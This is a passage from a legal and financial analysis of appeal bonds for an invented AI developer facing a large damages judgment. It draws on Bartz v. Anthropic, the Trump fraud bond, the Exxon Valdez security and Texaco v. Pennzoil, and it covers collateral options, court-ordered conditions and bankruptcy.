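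The reply that a company can still appeal is right in most cases. A bond for the judgment plus interest protects the creditor against a real loss, whereas Oregon's double bond exceeded the landlord's loss. But the reply is weak when the company would no longer exist by the time it won, and the constitutional argument is stronger when the rule is rigid and the bond exceeds what the creditor could lose.

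California comes closest to that description, because the invented developer's bond there, even with an admitted surety, would be $6 billion more than the judgment and two years of interest. A California court can waive a bond for an indigent party that cannot find sureties, but a company with $12 billion in cash is not indigent. Even in California, the developer's best constitutional claim is for a $16.5 billion bond, which would help little if the company could not post that amount either.

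### How an expected bond affects settlement

A bond requirement can raise the price of a settlement even if nobody posts the bond. Suppose the invented developer has a 30% chance of getting its judgment reversed. If it appeals, it can expect to owe 70% of $16.5 billion, or about $11.6 billion, so without a bond requirement it should settle for anything less. If the bond would cost it another $3 billion in premiums and lost business, it should pay up to about $14.6 billion to settle. The extra $3 billion is unrelated to whether the judgment is correct.

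Weak security instead pushes the victims to settle for less. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer will collapse during the appeal and leave almost nothing, their expected recovery falls from $11.6 billion to about $10.4 billion. They should then accept roughly $1.2 billion less, again for a reason unrelated to the merits. A judge who lowers the bond therefore can't remove the settlement pressure, because some of it shifts to the victims.

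Before trial, the effect is harder to see because the defendant does not know whether it will lose, how large the award will be, or whether the judge will reduce the bond. The only AI developer known to have raised the issue in a case of this size did so before trial.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about pirated books, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it might be unable to post an appeal bond. The case involved no physical harm and never produced a judgment after trial.

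Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training an AI model on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows. He refused to extend that ruling to the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a central library. On July 17 he let the authors represent a class of copyright owners, and the trial was due to start on December 1.

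Copyright law lets a jury award damages for each work without proof of loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. ChatGPT Is Eating the World calculated totals for Anthropic ranging from $300 million (10,000 works at $30,000 each) to $900 billion (six million works at the maximum). Anthropic could not have paid the higher figures. It had raised just under $15 billion by March 2025 and expected to burn about $3 billion that year, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's piracy could make its copyright battle existential*. The newsletter Obsolete put the funding at $17.2 billion and noted that much of it was cloud-computing credit from Amazon and Google.

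On July 24, Anthropic (2025) asked Alsup to pause the case while it sought permission to appeal the class ruling. It warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages and pressure to settle, but did not yet mention a bond.

A week later, Anthropic petitioned the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It called the ruling a "death knell," meaning an order that forces a party to give up regardless of the merits. The company said it was operating at a loss and might be unable to post an appeal bond, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). In the petition, it complained of "inordinate pressure on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

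Five industry groups supported the petition in a brief (TechNet et al., 2025). They blamed the settlement pressure on the size of the class and on damages that require no proof of harm, and cited a study finding that virtually all certified class actions end in settlement if they survive until trial.

Alsup refused the pause on August 11. In his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he wrote that Anthropic's forecast depended on the company losing badly at every stage and then facing a bond large enough to destroy it. "This piles assumption upon assumption," he said, since the jury might still vindicate Anthropic completely. He added that a large loss would reflect major wrongdoing.

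Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay two days later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reports that the company raised a different harm in that motion, damage to its reputation if up to seven million people were notified of the case.

The authors also told the Ninth Circuit that an agreement to cap the bond at $5 billion undercut the death-knell claim, according to Mealey's, in *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici’s Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025), which does not give the terms of the agreement. Alsup would still have had to approve the security under Rule 62(b), although a judge has little reason to demand more than the creditor wants.

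The Ninth Circuit never ruled on the petition or the emergency motion. On August 26, Anthropic asked it to put both on hold because the two sides had reached a deal (IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025)). Under the terms, released on September 5, Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from one of the authors' law firms, called this the largest known copyright recovery in the United States.

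#### Was the fear of a bond reasonable?

Alsup was right that several things had to go wrong for the disaster to happen. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the final list contained 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million that the company and its supporters had talked about. Damages for those works would have been $72.4 billion at the statutory maximum but about $362 million at the $750 minimum, which Anthropic could have bonded.

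But a small chance of ruin can push a company to settle. If Anthropic had an even chance of failing at each of four steps (winning the trial, keeping the award affordable, getting the bond reduced, and finding a surety or new investors), its chance of failing at all four would be about 6%. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March, so their expected loss would be about $3.8 billion, more than twice the settlement. These odds are invented, and the four steps aren't independent. The calculation shows only that Anthropic could have a reason to worry even if Alsup was right about the chain of assumptions.

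The $5 billion cap would have removed much of that worry. It would have limited Anthropic's bond only if the jury awarded more than about $10,400 for each listed work. Obsolete estimated the cost of a bond at 1–2% a year plus full collateral, so the premium on $5 billion would have been $50 million to $100 million a year. Anthropic would have found it hard to post $5 billion of collateral in July, but easier in September, when investors put in $13 billion.

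Obsolete also pointed out that judges routinely cut huge statutory awards. The *Dillon* factors also gave Anthropic some hope. ChatGPT Is Eating the World doubted that any of them applied, except perhaps the fourth. But the fourth is for debtors that can obviously pay, and Anthropic could not have paid a $100 billion verdict. The fifth, on danger to other creditors, fit Anthropic's situation better.

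#### Did the bond cause the settlement?

There is no good evidence that it did. Anthropic's petition shows that the company worried about a bond, or at least thought the point would help its appeal. A party asking for an early appeal has a strong incentive to describe its situation as desperate, and by August 18 the plaintiffs were already citing the $5 billion cap.

Anthropic had other reasons to settle. It had failed to get the piracy claims dismissed, it faced a certified class, and Alsup would not delay a trial less than four months away. The authors had reasons too. The *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which their lawyers drafted, says that success at trial was not assured and that the Ninth Circuit petition was fully briefed when the parties settled. It attributes the deal to several mediation sessions. The bond may have affected the settlement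 amount, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

The settlement gave Anthropic time to pay. It is paying in four installments that end in September 2027, according to Writer Beware, whereas a bond would have tied up collateral for the whole sum at once. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal on July 20, 2026. She rejected complaints that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). A class member and some law firms that wanted a share of the fees then appealed.

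Plaintiffs in a catastrophic-harm case can use the authors' tactic of agreeing to cap the bond before trial, which can weaken the argument that a huge bond will make an appeal impossible. But injured people may be much less willing to do this than the authors were, because they may need the money for medical care. If the developer fails during the appeal, the part of their judgment above the cap could be worth very little.

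### A fast-growing developer that runs at a loss

The exemption is hardest to apply to a developer like the hypothetical one, which is growing quickly and losing money, because almost any large bond will harm it. The table assumes that the developer posts the security in cash, raises no new money and keeps spending at the same rate.

| Cash posted as security | Coverage ratio | Cash left | Months until the cash runs out |
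|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $12bn | 18 |
| $1bn | 7% | $11bn | 16.5 |
| $4bn | 27% | $8bn | 12 |
| $6bn | 40% | $6bn | 9 |
| $12bn | 80% | $0 | 0 |

Each billion dollars of security shortens the time the developer can operate by six weeks. On these assumptions, the developer runs out of cash before the two-year appeal ends, however much security it posts. The creditor needs security because any cash the developer does not post will be gone before the appellate court rules.

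In Texas, the exemption matters little for this developer because security is capped at $25 million, and posting that sum can hardly count as substantial harm to it. If another legislature copied the exemption without the fixed-dollar cap, a judge would have to lower the security to a sum that, in the wording FindLaw reproduces, "will not cause the judgment debtor substantial economic harm." For this developer, that sum could be close to zero. A company that spent its money faster would have to post less security.

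Three refinements would make the test more sensible.

First, the judge should count only the harm that the bond adds. The developer has to raise money during the appeal even without a bond, so the judge should ask whether it can raise enough for the bond as well.

A loss to shareholders should not count either. If the verdict cut the developer's valuation to $50 billion and the developer sold $16.5 billion of new shares to fund the bond, the new investors would own about a quarter of the company. This would hurt the existing owners, but the company would keep operating with the same assets and staff. The Texas statute refers to harm to the judgment debtor, which is the company. Owners also ordinarily rank behind creditors.

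Third, the judge should ask how much of the spending the developer could postpone. This is harder to decide because a company that stops training new models may lose customers to rivals, which would leave less for the creditor too, and judges are not well placed to make business decisions for an AI company. Still, a developer that asks disaster victims to bear more risk should explain why it cannot delay a training run.

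The result can change completely depending on whether the developer can cut its spending or raise money. If it can do neither, it needs $16 billion over two years and has $12 billion, so it can't afford to post anything. If it can postpone $3 billion of spending a year and investors will provide $10 billion despite the verdict, it has $22 billion and needs $10 billion to operate. After keeping $2 billion in reserve, it could post $10 billion, which is two-thirds of the judgment. The developer knows far more than the creditor about its budget and its investors, so it makes sense that the developer has to prove how much it can cut and raise. An investor's signed offer or written refusal would be better evidence than a forecast.

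Lowering the security also makes sense only if it will keep the company in business. If investors would fund the developer's operations but not a $16.5 billion bond, a reduction could save a business that might win its appeal. If investors would not fund the company at all, it will probably fail whatever the size of the bond, and a reduction would mostly let it spend the victims' money on suppliers and staff for a few more months. The Texas test does not distinguish between these situations, but a judge with discretion under Rule 62 can do so and should refuse a reduction in the second.

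The amount the judge sets may soon be out of date. In July 2025, Anthropic said it might be unable to post a bond. Fifteen months later, its prospectus showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. If a court had lowered Anthropic's security at the start of a two-year appeal, the creditors would have had a strong case for raising it again before the appeal ended. An order that lowers the security for hardship should therefore schedule regular reviews of the debtor's finances, perhaps every six months, and require the debtor to tell the creditor promptly when it raises new money.

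## Choosing the form of security and its conditions

A judge who has set an amount must also decide what the developer may post as security. Used chips worth $10 billion may lose value before the appeal ends, while $10 billion in Treasury bills will be worth about the same. Rule 62(b) allows "a bond or other security," so a federal judge has a wide choice, whether or not the judge has agreed to accept less than the full amount.

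### What sureties can supply

The US Treasury keeps a list of sureties whose bonds the federal government accepts, and many federal courts use the same list for appeal bonds. Each listed company has an underwriting limit, the most it may carry on one bond without help. The limit dates from a 1906 Treasury circular, which barred a surety from taking on a risk larger than 10% of its paid-up capital and surplus unless reinsurance covered the excess (Federal Register, 2022).

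Under the U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), a surety can still write a bond above its limit if it protects the excess with co-insurance, reinsurance or another approved method. In co-insurance, several sureties sign the bond, while in reinsurance one surety signs and pays other companies to share its loss. A creditor offered a co-insured bond should check whether each surety owes the whole sum or only its own share, because if a surety that owes only its share fails, that share is left unsecured.

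On paper, the surety industry could write the invented developer's $16.5 billion bond. In July 2024 the U.S. Treasury listed a limit of $21.9 billion for National Indemnity, a Berkshire Hathaway company, although its surety licenses did not cover New York. Other limits were much lower: $2.3 billion for State Farm Fire, $1.9 billion for Liberty Mutual, $1.8 billion for Nationwide, $814 million for Travelers Casualty and Surety, and $532 million for Zurich American. Those five limits total about $7.4 billion, less than half of the bond.

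But few sureties would want to come close to their limits for one customer. In the first nine months of 2025, Liberty Mutual and Travelers, the two largest groups, each wrote about $1.1 billion in surety premiums, according to the Surety & Fidelity Association of America's *Quarterly Countrywide Surety Top 100 Writers* (2025). At that pace, an uncollateralized loss of $16.5 billion would equal more than eleven years of Liberty Mutual's surety premiums.

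This is why sureties ask for so much collateral. A broker told Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, that sureties aim for a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of zero. They do pay some claims, mostly when builders fail to finish a job, but an appeal bond leaves little doubt about when the surety has to pay.

The largest bonds on record are well short of $16.5 billion. *Trump's $454 million bond for New York fraud case is not unprecedented* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2024) lists bonds of $1.3 billion for the software company SAP in 2011, $1.5 billion for the chip designer Marvell and $1 billion for Samsung in 2014, and $1 billion for Cox Communications in 2021. Marvell is the most encouraging example for a developer, since its parent company had annual revenue of only $5.5 billion. Still, the developer's bond would be eleven times Marvell's and more than twice the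 $6.75 billion that Exxon posted.

The surety's finances also matter during a long appeal. Treasury certificates expire every July 31, and the federal regulations in eCFR's *Surety Companies Doing Business with the United States* require certified companies to report their finances every quarter. A two-year appeal will run through two renewals, so the order approving a bond should require the developer to replace any surety that loses its certificate.

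### The Trump bond

A debtor whose wealth is mostly in assets that sureties don't want can struggle to get a bond, as the New York civil fraud case against Donald Trump shows. The defendants had a $464 million judgment against them for overstating the value of properties to banks and insurers, and they offered sureties a mixture of cash and unmortgaged real estate. Jacobs (2024) reports that only Chubb was willing to consider the real estate, and it eventually declined too. The general counsel of the sureties' trade association explained that her members want assets they can sell quickly, without going through a bankruptcy to get them.

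Trump's broker called a bond of this size "rarely, if ever, seen," according to Insurance Insider US's *Trump $464mn appeal bond termed 'commercially unattainable'*. The state's lawyers countered that the defendants could divide the bond among several sureties or let the court hold some of the real estate during the appeal. They also argued that a lower bond would leave the state at risk of having to sell the buildings itself.

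The defendants had faced a requirement of 120% of the penalty in cash, according to Carrier Management (2024). After the appeals court lowered the security to $175 million, Trump posted a bond on April 1, 2024. The state questioned whether the surety was strong enough. The two sides settled that dispute by agreeing that the $175 million collateral would stay in cash under the surety's control and that the state would receive monthly statements.

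In August 2025 a five-judge appellate panel threw out the whole penalty as an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment (JURIST, 2025, *New York appeals court rejects $465M award in Trump civil fraud case*). The judges disagreed about whether the fraud findings were sound, but they left the other sanctions in place (Fortune, 2025). Trump appealed to the state's highest court, and the appeal was still pending in November 2026, when 17 state attorneys general urged the court to reject it (Simpson, 2026, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*).

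The reduction has not cost the state anything so far, but nobody knew in 2024 how the appeal would end. If the penalty had survived and Trump had refused to pay, the state would have had to collect the $289 million not covered by the bond from other property. The case only weakly supports letting a developer post 38% of what it owes, because a developer's cash, chips and contracts can be gone in two years, while buildings in New York can't be moved and are hard to hide.

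### The Exxon Valdez security

Exxon, by contrast, could easily provide security but provided far too much. Its $6.75 billion bond was 35% more than the jury's $5 billion punitive award. After the trial judge cut the award to $4 billion, Exxon posted $4.806 billion for a later appeal.

Exxon prepared for a bill of this size by arranging a $4.8 billion credit line in 1994. J.P. Morgan, one of the lenders, paid the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to take over the risk that Exxon would default, in an early credit default swap. An AI developer's banks could try to spread their risk in the same way, but they would have to pay much more for protection against default by a company that loses $8 billion a year.

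The Supreme Court's final figure was about a tenth of the jury's award, so the first bond was more than thirteen times what Exxon ultimately owed in punitive damages. At a fee of 1% a year, $6.75 billion of security would cost $67.5 million annually, and the fees would exceed the final award in less than eight years. Exxon probably paid a lower rate because its credit was excellent. A company with weaker credit would not get that rate, so an order should let the developer reduce its security promptly if a court cuts the award, without waiting for the last appeal.

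### Comparing the alternatives

The table covers the main substitutes for a surety bond. The times are rough estimates and ignore the delay that a bankruptcy could add.

| Form of security | Time to turn it into cash | Effect of an AI catastrophe on its value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or Treasury bills held by the court or an escrow agent | Days | None |
| Letter of credit | Days after a proper demand | None, if the bank is sound |
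| Guarantee from a parent or investor | Weeks if the guarantor pays, a year or more if it fights | Small for a diversified company, severe for one that owns little except the developer |
| Pledged shares in the developer | Weeks if the shares are listed, months if they are not | Severe |
| Lien on chips | Weeks to months | Moderate, or severe if the whole industry cuts back |
| Lien on data centers | Many months | Moderate |
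| Installments | Days for money already paid | Severe for payments still due |

By the time of the judgment, the catastrophe will be years in the past, so an appraiser can take it into account when valuing the developer's shares. The creditor should worry more about later events. A decision upholding the judgment could itself lower the share price just as the creditor needs to sell. A second accident or a law restricting the developer's models could do the same.

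**Cash and Treasury bills.** When a surety demands full cash collateral, the developer may as well deposit the cash directly. The creditor gets the same protection, and the developer avoids the premium. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a California smoker's case that Rendleman cites, the parties agreed to use Treasury bills instead of a bond. Treasury bills pay interest, which can stay in the account and add to the security.

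**Letters of credit.** The creditor can draw on a letter of credit without proving anything about the developer's finances, as long as its demand matches the letter's terms. The letter should last until the appeal is over, or let the creditor draw the whole sum if the bank declines to renew it. A bank that doubts the developer's credit will ask for cash collateral, and the letter then reduces the developer's liquidity as much as a bond would. An ordinary credit line is much weaker security, because a bank can often refuse to lend to a company that has broken its loan terms, which is when the creditor would need the money. Mayer Brown notes that one federal appeals court nevertheless allowed debtors to post an unused home equity line.

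**Guarantees.** A guarantee adds something only if the guarantor has money of its own. Alphabet could usefully guarantee a judgment against its AI subsidiary, but a holding company whose only asset is the developer could not. The creditor should also insist that the guarantor promise to pay on demand, since otherwise the creditor may have to sue the guarantor to collect.

Philip Morris combined a parent's promise with installments in the Illinois *Price* case, where its security totaled $6.8 billion. It placed in escrow a $6 billion note that its parent, Altria, already owed it, and was to pay the other $800 million in cash in four quarterly installments. This was reasonable for a profitable company whose parent also owned most of the food company Kraft. With a weaker parent, the note would have given the smokers much less than $6 billion of protection.

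In a 1973 Pennsylvania case, a federal court let a defendant place securities in escrow instead of posting a $1.2 million bond, because the bond would have done it irreparable harm. Shares in an unrelated listed company can work well as security if the court values them below their market price. Shares in the developer are worth least when it cannot pay, and if the developer pledges its own unissued shares, the creditor will have nothing to sell after a collapse. Shares pledged by a founder or an investor could be more useful early in the appeal, while they still have buyers.

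**Chips and data centers.** A lien on equipment lets the creditor sell it and be paid from the proceeds before unsecured creditors. The creditor must file the lien publicly and search for earlier lenders, who will be paid first. Chips are easy to move and lose value quickly, so the court should require an inventory by serial number and location. A data center keeps some value for its land, building and power connection even if demand for AI falls. But a buyer has to take on a large, specialized property, and may bargain hard if several developers are selling at once. The court should value both at what a hurried sale would bring after two more years of wear.

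**Installments** suit a developer that expects new investment. A promise to pay $500 million next quarter adds no protection on its own, so the court should count only money already paid. It should also schedule the payments early, since the developer's ability to make them falls as its cash runs down.

### Why model weights make poor collateral

An AI developer may offer to pledge its model weights, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars to the company. A better model could reduce their value. Unlike buildings and chips, weights are also files that can be copied, and the developer must keep a working copy to earn revenue. The creditor therefore cannot take sole possession without shutting down the business that would pay the judgment, and if a copy leaks, the lien may be worth nothing.

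A forced sale of the model would also be difficult. A buyer would need enough computing power to run it, and probably some of the engineers who built it. Governments might block a sale to a foreign company. If the model had contributed to a disaster, a regulator or judge might forbid anyone to use it. Auctioning such a model could also put more people in danger, so victims' compensation should not depend on selling it.

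A judge should give model weights no value as security, but should still order the developer not to transfer them. If the developer moved its best model to a new affiliate, the creditor would be left with a claim against a shell company.

### Conditions that can replace part of a bond

Conditions cost much less than collateral, but they don't provide money to pay the judgment. They reduce the chance that the developer's money will disappear and give the judge an early warning if it starts to.

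In *Polar Equipment v. Brunswick* (1992), an Alaska court let the debtor leave the punitive part of a judgment unbonded as long as its net worth stayed at least ten times the unbonded amount. Mayer Brown recommends this approach to defendants. On those terms, the hypothetical developer would need a net worth of $50 billion to leave its $5 billion of punitive damages unbonded. With its book net worth of $30 billion, it could leave $3 billion unbonded at the start, but only $1.4 billion if its net worth fell to $14 billion during the appeal.

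In one federal case, the court required no bond from a debtor worth 47 times the award. But net worth is the wrong measure to rely on for an AI developer. The company could meet the ratio of ten with research equipment and long-term investments and still be unable to pay its staff. A judge who borrows from *Polar* should also require a minimum amount of cash. The order should specify how to measure net worth, or the developer may argue that its $300 billion valuation puts it well above the required $50 billion.

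Limits on payments to insiders are the easiest condition to justify. The developer should not pay dividends, buy back shares or lend money to its affiliates while its appeal delays payment to the people it injured. A growing developer probably doesn't pay dividends anyway, so banning them would have little effect on it. Buybacks of employees' shares are more common and could take billions of dollars out of the company.

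The order should also restrict transfers of valuable assets and new liens on them, with an exception for ordinary business so the developer can still buy computing power and pay salaries. A workable rule would require the developer to notify the creditor before any unusual deal above $100 million, and would ban transfers to affiliates for less than fair value. The judge could then review the few transactions that matter without running the company.

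Financial reports make the other conditions enforceable. In *Northern Indiana v. Carbon County* (1986), the Seventh Circuit treated periodic reports as a possible substitute for a bond when the debtor was a utility that could clearly pay. A developer with enough cash for 18 months should report its balance every month. The creditor's lawyers may have to keep the figures confidential, because rivals and investors would want to see them.

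If the reports show financial trouble, the developer should have to add security. This duty needs an early trigger. A developer with only one month of cash left can't post another billion dollars, and if the judge then ends the stay, the creditor will have to compete with the developer's other creditors for what remains. A trigger at six months of cash leaves time to raise money or hand over more assets.

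Judges can also reduce the risk by speeding up the appeal. Rendleman notes that *Olympia* listed faster oral argument among the alternatives to a bond, along with a lien and an order against transfers. Each month saved would leave the hypothetical developer with about $670 million more from which the creditor could collect.

### Orders against hiding assets

A creditor that suspects the developer of hiding assets can ask for an order freezing them. But in *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal judges could not freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to protect an ordinary claim for damages. That limit does not apply once the creditor has its judgment, and a debtor that asks for a stay has little reason to object to a condition that it keep its property where the creditor can find it.

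The order should name the developer's officers and the affiliates it controls, and the creditor should send copies to the banks that hold the developer's accounts. Anyone who knowingly helps break the order then risks punishment for contempt of court. The developer should also swear to a list of its assets, including accounts abroad and digital currency, so that the creditor can tell later if something is missing.

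But such an order does not give the creditor priority. If the developer breaks it by mortgaging a data center to a lender that knows nothing about the case, the lender may keep its mortgage, and the creditor can only ask the court to hold the developer in contempt. A lien on the data center gives better protection because the lender would find it in the public records. The creditor can also ask to keep any liens it already has. The Mississippi Supreme Court allowed this in *Fitch v. Valentine* (2007), where the debtor had posted other security in place of a bond.

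### A package for the invented developer

If the hypothetical developer can neither cut its spending nor raise money, no choice of collateral will save it. Suppose instead, as in the more hopeful case described earlier, that it can postpone $3 billion of spending a year and that investors will provide $10 billion. Suppose also that it owns $10 billion of data centers and $10 billion of chips, at book value, with no earlier liens. It could then offer this package:

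| Part of the package | At the start | After nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills in escrow | $6bn | $10bn |
| Letter of credit arranged by a large investor | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Lien on data centers, counted at 30% of book value | $3bn | $3bn |
| Lien on chips, counted at 20% of book value | $2bn | $2bn |
| Total | $12.5bn | $16.5bn |
| Coverage ratio | 83% | 110% |

The developer would start with $6 billion of free cash and have $2.25 billion after nine months. The investors would then pay in $10 billion, and $4 billion of it would go straight into escrow. The developer would finish the two-year appeal with about $2 billion, less fees.

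The Treasury bills and the letter of credit would eventually total $11.5 billion. That would cover the $10 billion of compensatory damages and $1 billion of interest on them, even if the liens were worthless. The riskier collateral would mostly support the punitive damages, which an appellate court is more likely to cut.

The cost estimates assume that the surety charges 1% a year and requires full cash collateral. They also assume that the investor charges 3% a year for the letter of credit, the escrow agent charges 0.05%, and valuing and checking the pledged equipment costs 0.25% of its counted value each year. Using a 9% annual cost of capital for the developer and a 4% yield on Treasury bills, each dollar the developer ties up costs it a net 5 cents a year.

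| Cost over two years | Package | $16.5bn bond with full cash collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Surety premium | – | $330m |
| Letter of credit | $90m | – |
| Escrow agent | $9m | – |
| Valuing and checking equipment | $25m | – |
| Cost of tying up cash | $850m | $1,650m |
| Total | $974m | $1,980m |

The package costs about half as much as the bond, and about four-fifths of the saving comes from tying up less cash. Lower fees account for the rest, so a developer has less to gain from negotiating the premium with sureties than from reducing the cash it ties up. Part of the saving comes at the creditor's expense, because it would hold $5 billion of claims on equipment instead of cash.

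The judge should attach these conditions:

- The investors sign binding commitments by the end of month six and pay by the end of month nine.
- The developer keeps at least $1.5 billion in free cash and reports its balance monthly.
- It pays no dividends, buys back no shares and moves no model weights, chips or cash to affiliates without the court's permission.
- It adds security if the equipment's appraised value falls below $5 billion, and may withdraw some if a court cuts the award.
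- If it breaks a condition and does not fix the problem within ten days, the creditor can ask the judge to end the stay immediately.

The month-six deadline matters most. If the investors have not signed by then, the developer will still have $3.5 billion in free cash, and the creditor will have $7.5 billion in Treasury bills and the letter of credit. The judge can then demand more security or let the creditor start collecting while the developer still has cash. By month nine, that cash would fall by another $1.25 billion.

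A creditor might reasonably reject the package at first because it initially covers only 83% of the judgment, or half if the liens don't count. The judge should approve it only if the investors' offer is credible and the developer has shown it cannot put in more cash upfront. Without an offer from investors, the $4 billion payment is too speculative for the judge to count.

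## Allowing for bankruptcy and other victims

Even security that keeps its value may not protect the judgment creditor if the developer goes bankrupt during the appeal. If it does protect that creditor, it can leave less money for other victims whose claims reach judgment later. Texaco's dispute with Pennzoil is the best-known example of a bond requirement pushing a company into bankruptcy.

### Texaco v. Pennzoil

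In January 1984, Pennzoil made what it considered a binding deal to buy about three-sevenths of Getty Oil for $110 a share. Texaco then bought the shares for $128 each, and Pennzoil sued Texaco in Houston for interfering with the deal. On November 19, 1985, the jury awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages. The court entered judgment on December 10 for $11.12 billion, including interest, and the amount then grew by about $3 million a day.

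To stop Pennzoil from collecting, Texaco had to post a bond covering at least the judgment, interest and costs. *Supersedeas* (Moore, 2016) traces that Texas rule to 1940; before then, the state required twice the judgment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pennzoil Co. v. Texaco Inc* (1987), Justice Lewis Powell put the bond at more than $13 billion. Nobody could supply a bond that large. *Texaco Inc. v. Pennzoil Company* (Mansfield, 1986) cited an estimate that all the world's sureties together could write at most $1.5 billion, and the terms of Texaco's existing debt kept it from borrowing the money against its assets.

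The verdict hurt Texaco before Pennzoil had collected anything. Texaco's share price fell, rating agencies downgraded its bonds, and suppliers refused to sell it crude oil on the usual terms.

Texaco took its constitutional challenge to the bond requirement to the federal court in White Plains, New York, where it had its headquarters, rather than to the Texas courts. In January 1986, Judge Charles Brieant barred Pennzoil from collecting or recording liens, on condition that Texaco post $1 billion, or 9% of the judgment. Brieant chose that figure by predicting that Pennzoil's compensatory damages could not properly exceed $800 million, then adding $200 million for interest, costs and fees. For the bond, Texaco deposited 65 million shares of its Canadian subsidiary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Posts Pennzoil Suit Appeal Bond*.

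A federal appeals court upheld the order in February 1986. Mansfield, who wrote the opinion, rejected Brieant's method because a federal trial judge had no authority to second-guess a Texas jury's award. But he left the $1 billion in place. Texaco had an appraised net worth of $22.6 billion, and Pennzoil's chairman had said he did not doubt that Texaco could pay. Mansfield thought Texaco had a fair argument that such a rigid bond requirement denied it due process, though he stressed that the ruling was narrow.

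He also reasoned that waiting would do Pennzoil little harm, since it would rank the same among creditors whether Texaco went bankrupt immediately or later. That reasoning was sensible for a company as rich as Texaco. A creditor of the hypothetical developer would also keep its rank, but the net assets behind its claim could fall by half over a two-year appeal.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the federal order on April 6, 1987, but the justices disagreed about why. Justice Powell's opinion for a five-justice majority held that the federal courts should not have intervened, because Texaco could have raised its objections in Texas. It did not decide whether the bond rule was valid. Justices Brennan, Marshall and Stevens would have rejected Texaco's constitutional claim outright. Brennan argued that a bankrupt Texaco could still pursue its appeal and then leave bankruptcy if it won.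 Justice Blackmun doubted that a company could go through a reorganization and return to business as usual, and he thought the claim was serious.

By then a Texas appeals court had upheld the judgment but cut the punitive damages to $1 billion. With interest, Texaco still owed nearly $11 billion. Two days after the Supreme Court's decision, a group of banks cut off its main short-term credit line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Files for Bankruptcy Relief*, Pennzoil offered to temporarily accept $5.6 billion in cash, letters of credit and other liquid collateral, but it wanted the full $11 billion within 30 days and limits on dividends. Texaco filed for bankruptcy on April 12, the same week it reported a net worth of $13.7 billion.

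Texaco used Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company stay in business while it works out a plan to repay its creditors. A company does not have to be insolvent to file, as Time's *a break in the action* pointed out. The filing halted a bond hearing that the Texas Court of Appeals had scheduled for the next day, so no court decided whether the bond requirement was constitutional as applied to Texaco. Pennzoil became an ordinary unsecured creditor, and an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pennzoil Seen Losing Leverage Over Texaco* said its award was worth less than it had been the day before.

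In November 1987 the Texas Supreme Court refused to hear Texaco's appeal, which left only a petition to the US Supreme Court that was unlikely to succeed. The bankruptcy judge then let creditors and shareholders propose their own plan. Pennzoil and a committee of Texaco's shareholders agreed on a $3 billion payment, and the creditors' committee endorsed it over management's objections (Los Angeles Times' *Texaco Creditors Back $3-Billion Settlement* (1987)). Texaco accepted within days. Schwartzberg (1988), in *In Re Texaco Inc*, approved the plan the following March.

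Pennzoil received 27% of the $11.26 billion that Texaco owed it by then. Texaco paid its other creditors in full, with interest, and its shareholders kept their shares. A plan that paid Pennzoil less than its full claim would have been hard to confirm without Pennzoil's acceptance (*Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Texaco Inc. (In Re Texaco Inc.)*). Pennzoil's chief negotiator testified that the company took the lower sum to end the dispute completely and quickly.

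The lack of a bond seems to explain only part of the discount. The day before the bankruptcy, while Pennzoil could still threaten to seize Texaco's property, it proposed settling for $4 billion to $5 billion, which meant giving up more than half of the judgment. The bankruptcy may have cost it another $1 billion to $2 billion. Pennzoil's legal position had improved in the meantime, so this further loss is more likely due to its loss of leverage.

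Bankruptcy would probably work less well for an AI developer than it did for Texaco. Texaco generated $4 billion of cash a year and expected the money to build up while it paid no dividends or interest on its debt (Los Angeles Times, *Value of Texaco, Pennzoil Stocks Falls $1.5 Billion*). It used $2.2 billion of cash and borrowed the rest of the $5.6 billion it needed to pay Pennzoil and its other creditors (Los Angeles Times, *Texaco Discloses Its Reorganization Plans*). The invented developer would keep losing money in bankruptcy because it would still have to pay for electricity, computing and staff. New lenders usually insist on being repaid before existing unsecured creditors, who would include the victims.

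### What bankruptcy does to a judgment

A company's bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from collecting debts, seizing property or recording new liens without the bankruptcy court's permission. It also halts the company's own appeal of a judgment against it until that court lets the appeal continue.

How much a creditor receives in bankruptcy depends mainly on whether it has collateral. A secured creditor is entitled to the value of its collateral and, if that is less than the debt, has an unsecured claim for the rest. After the costs of the bankruptcy and priority debts such as taxes and some wages are paid, unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. They usually get no interest for the period after the filing unless the company is solvent.

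Suppose the hypothetical developer files for bankruptcy just after losing its appeal and its assets sell for $27 billion. It owes $15 billion on the judgment and $30 billion to other creditors, all unsecured. The table ignores interest and costs.

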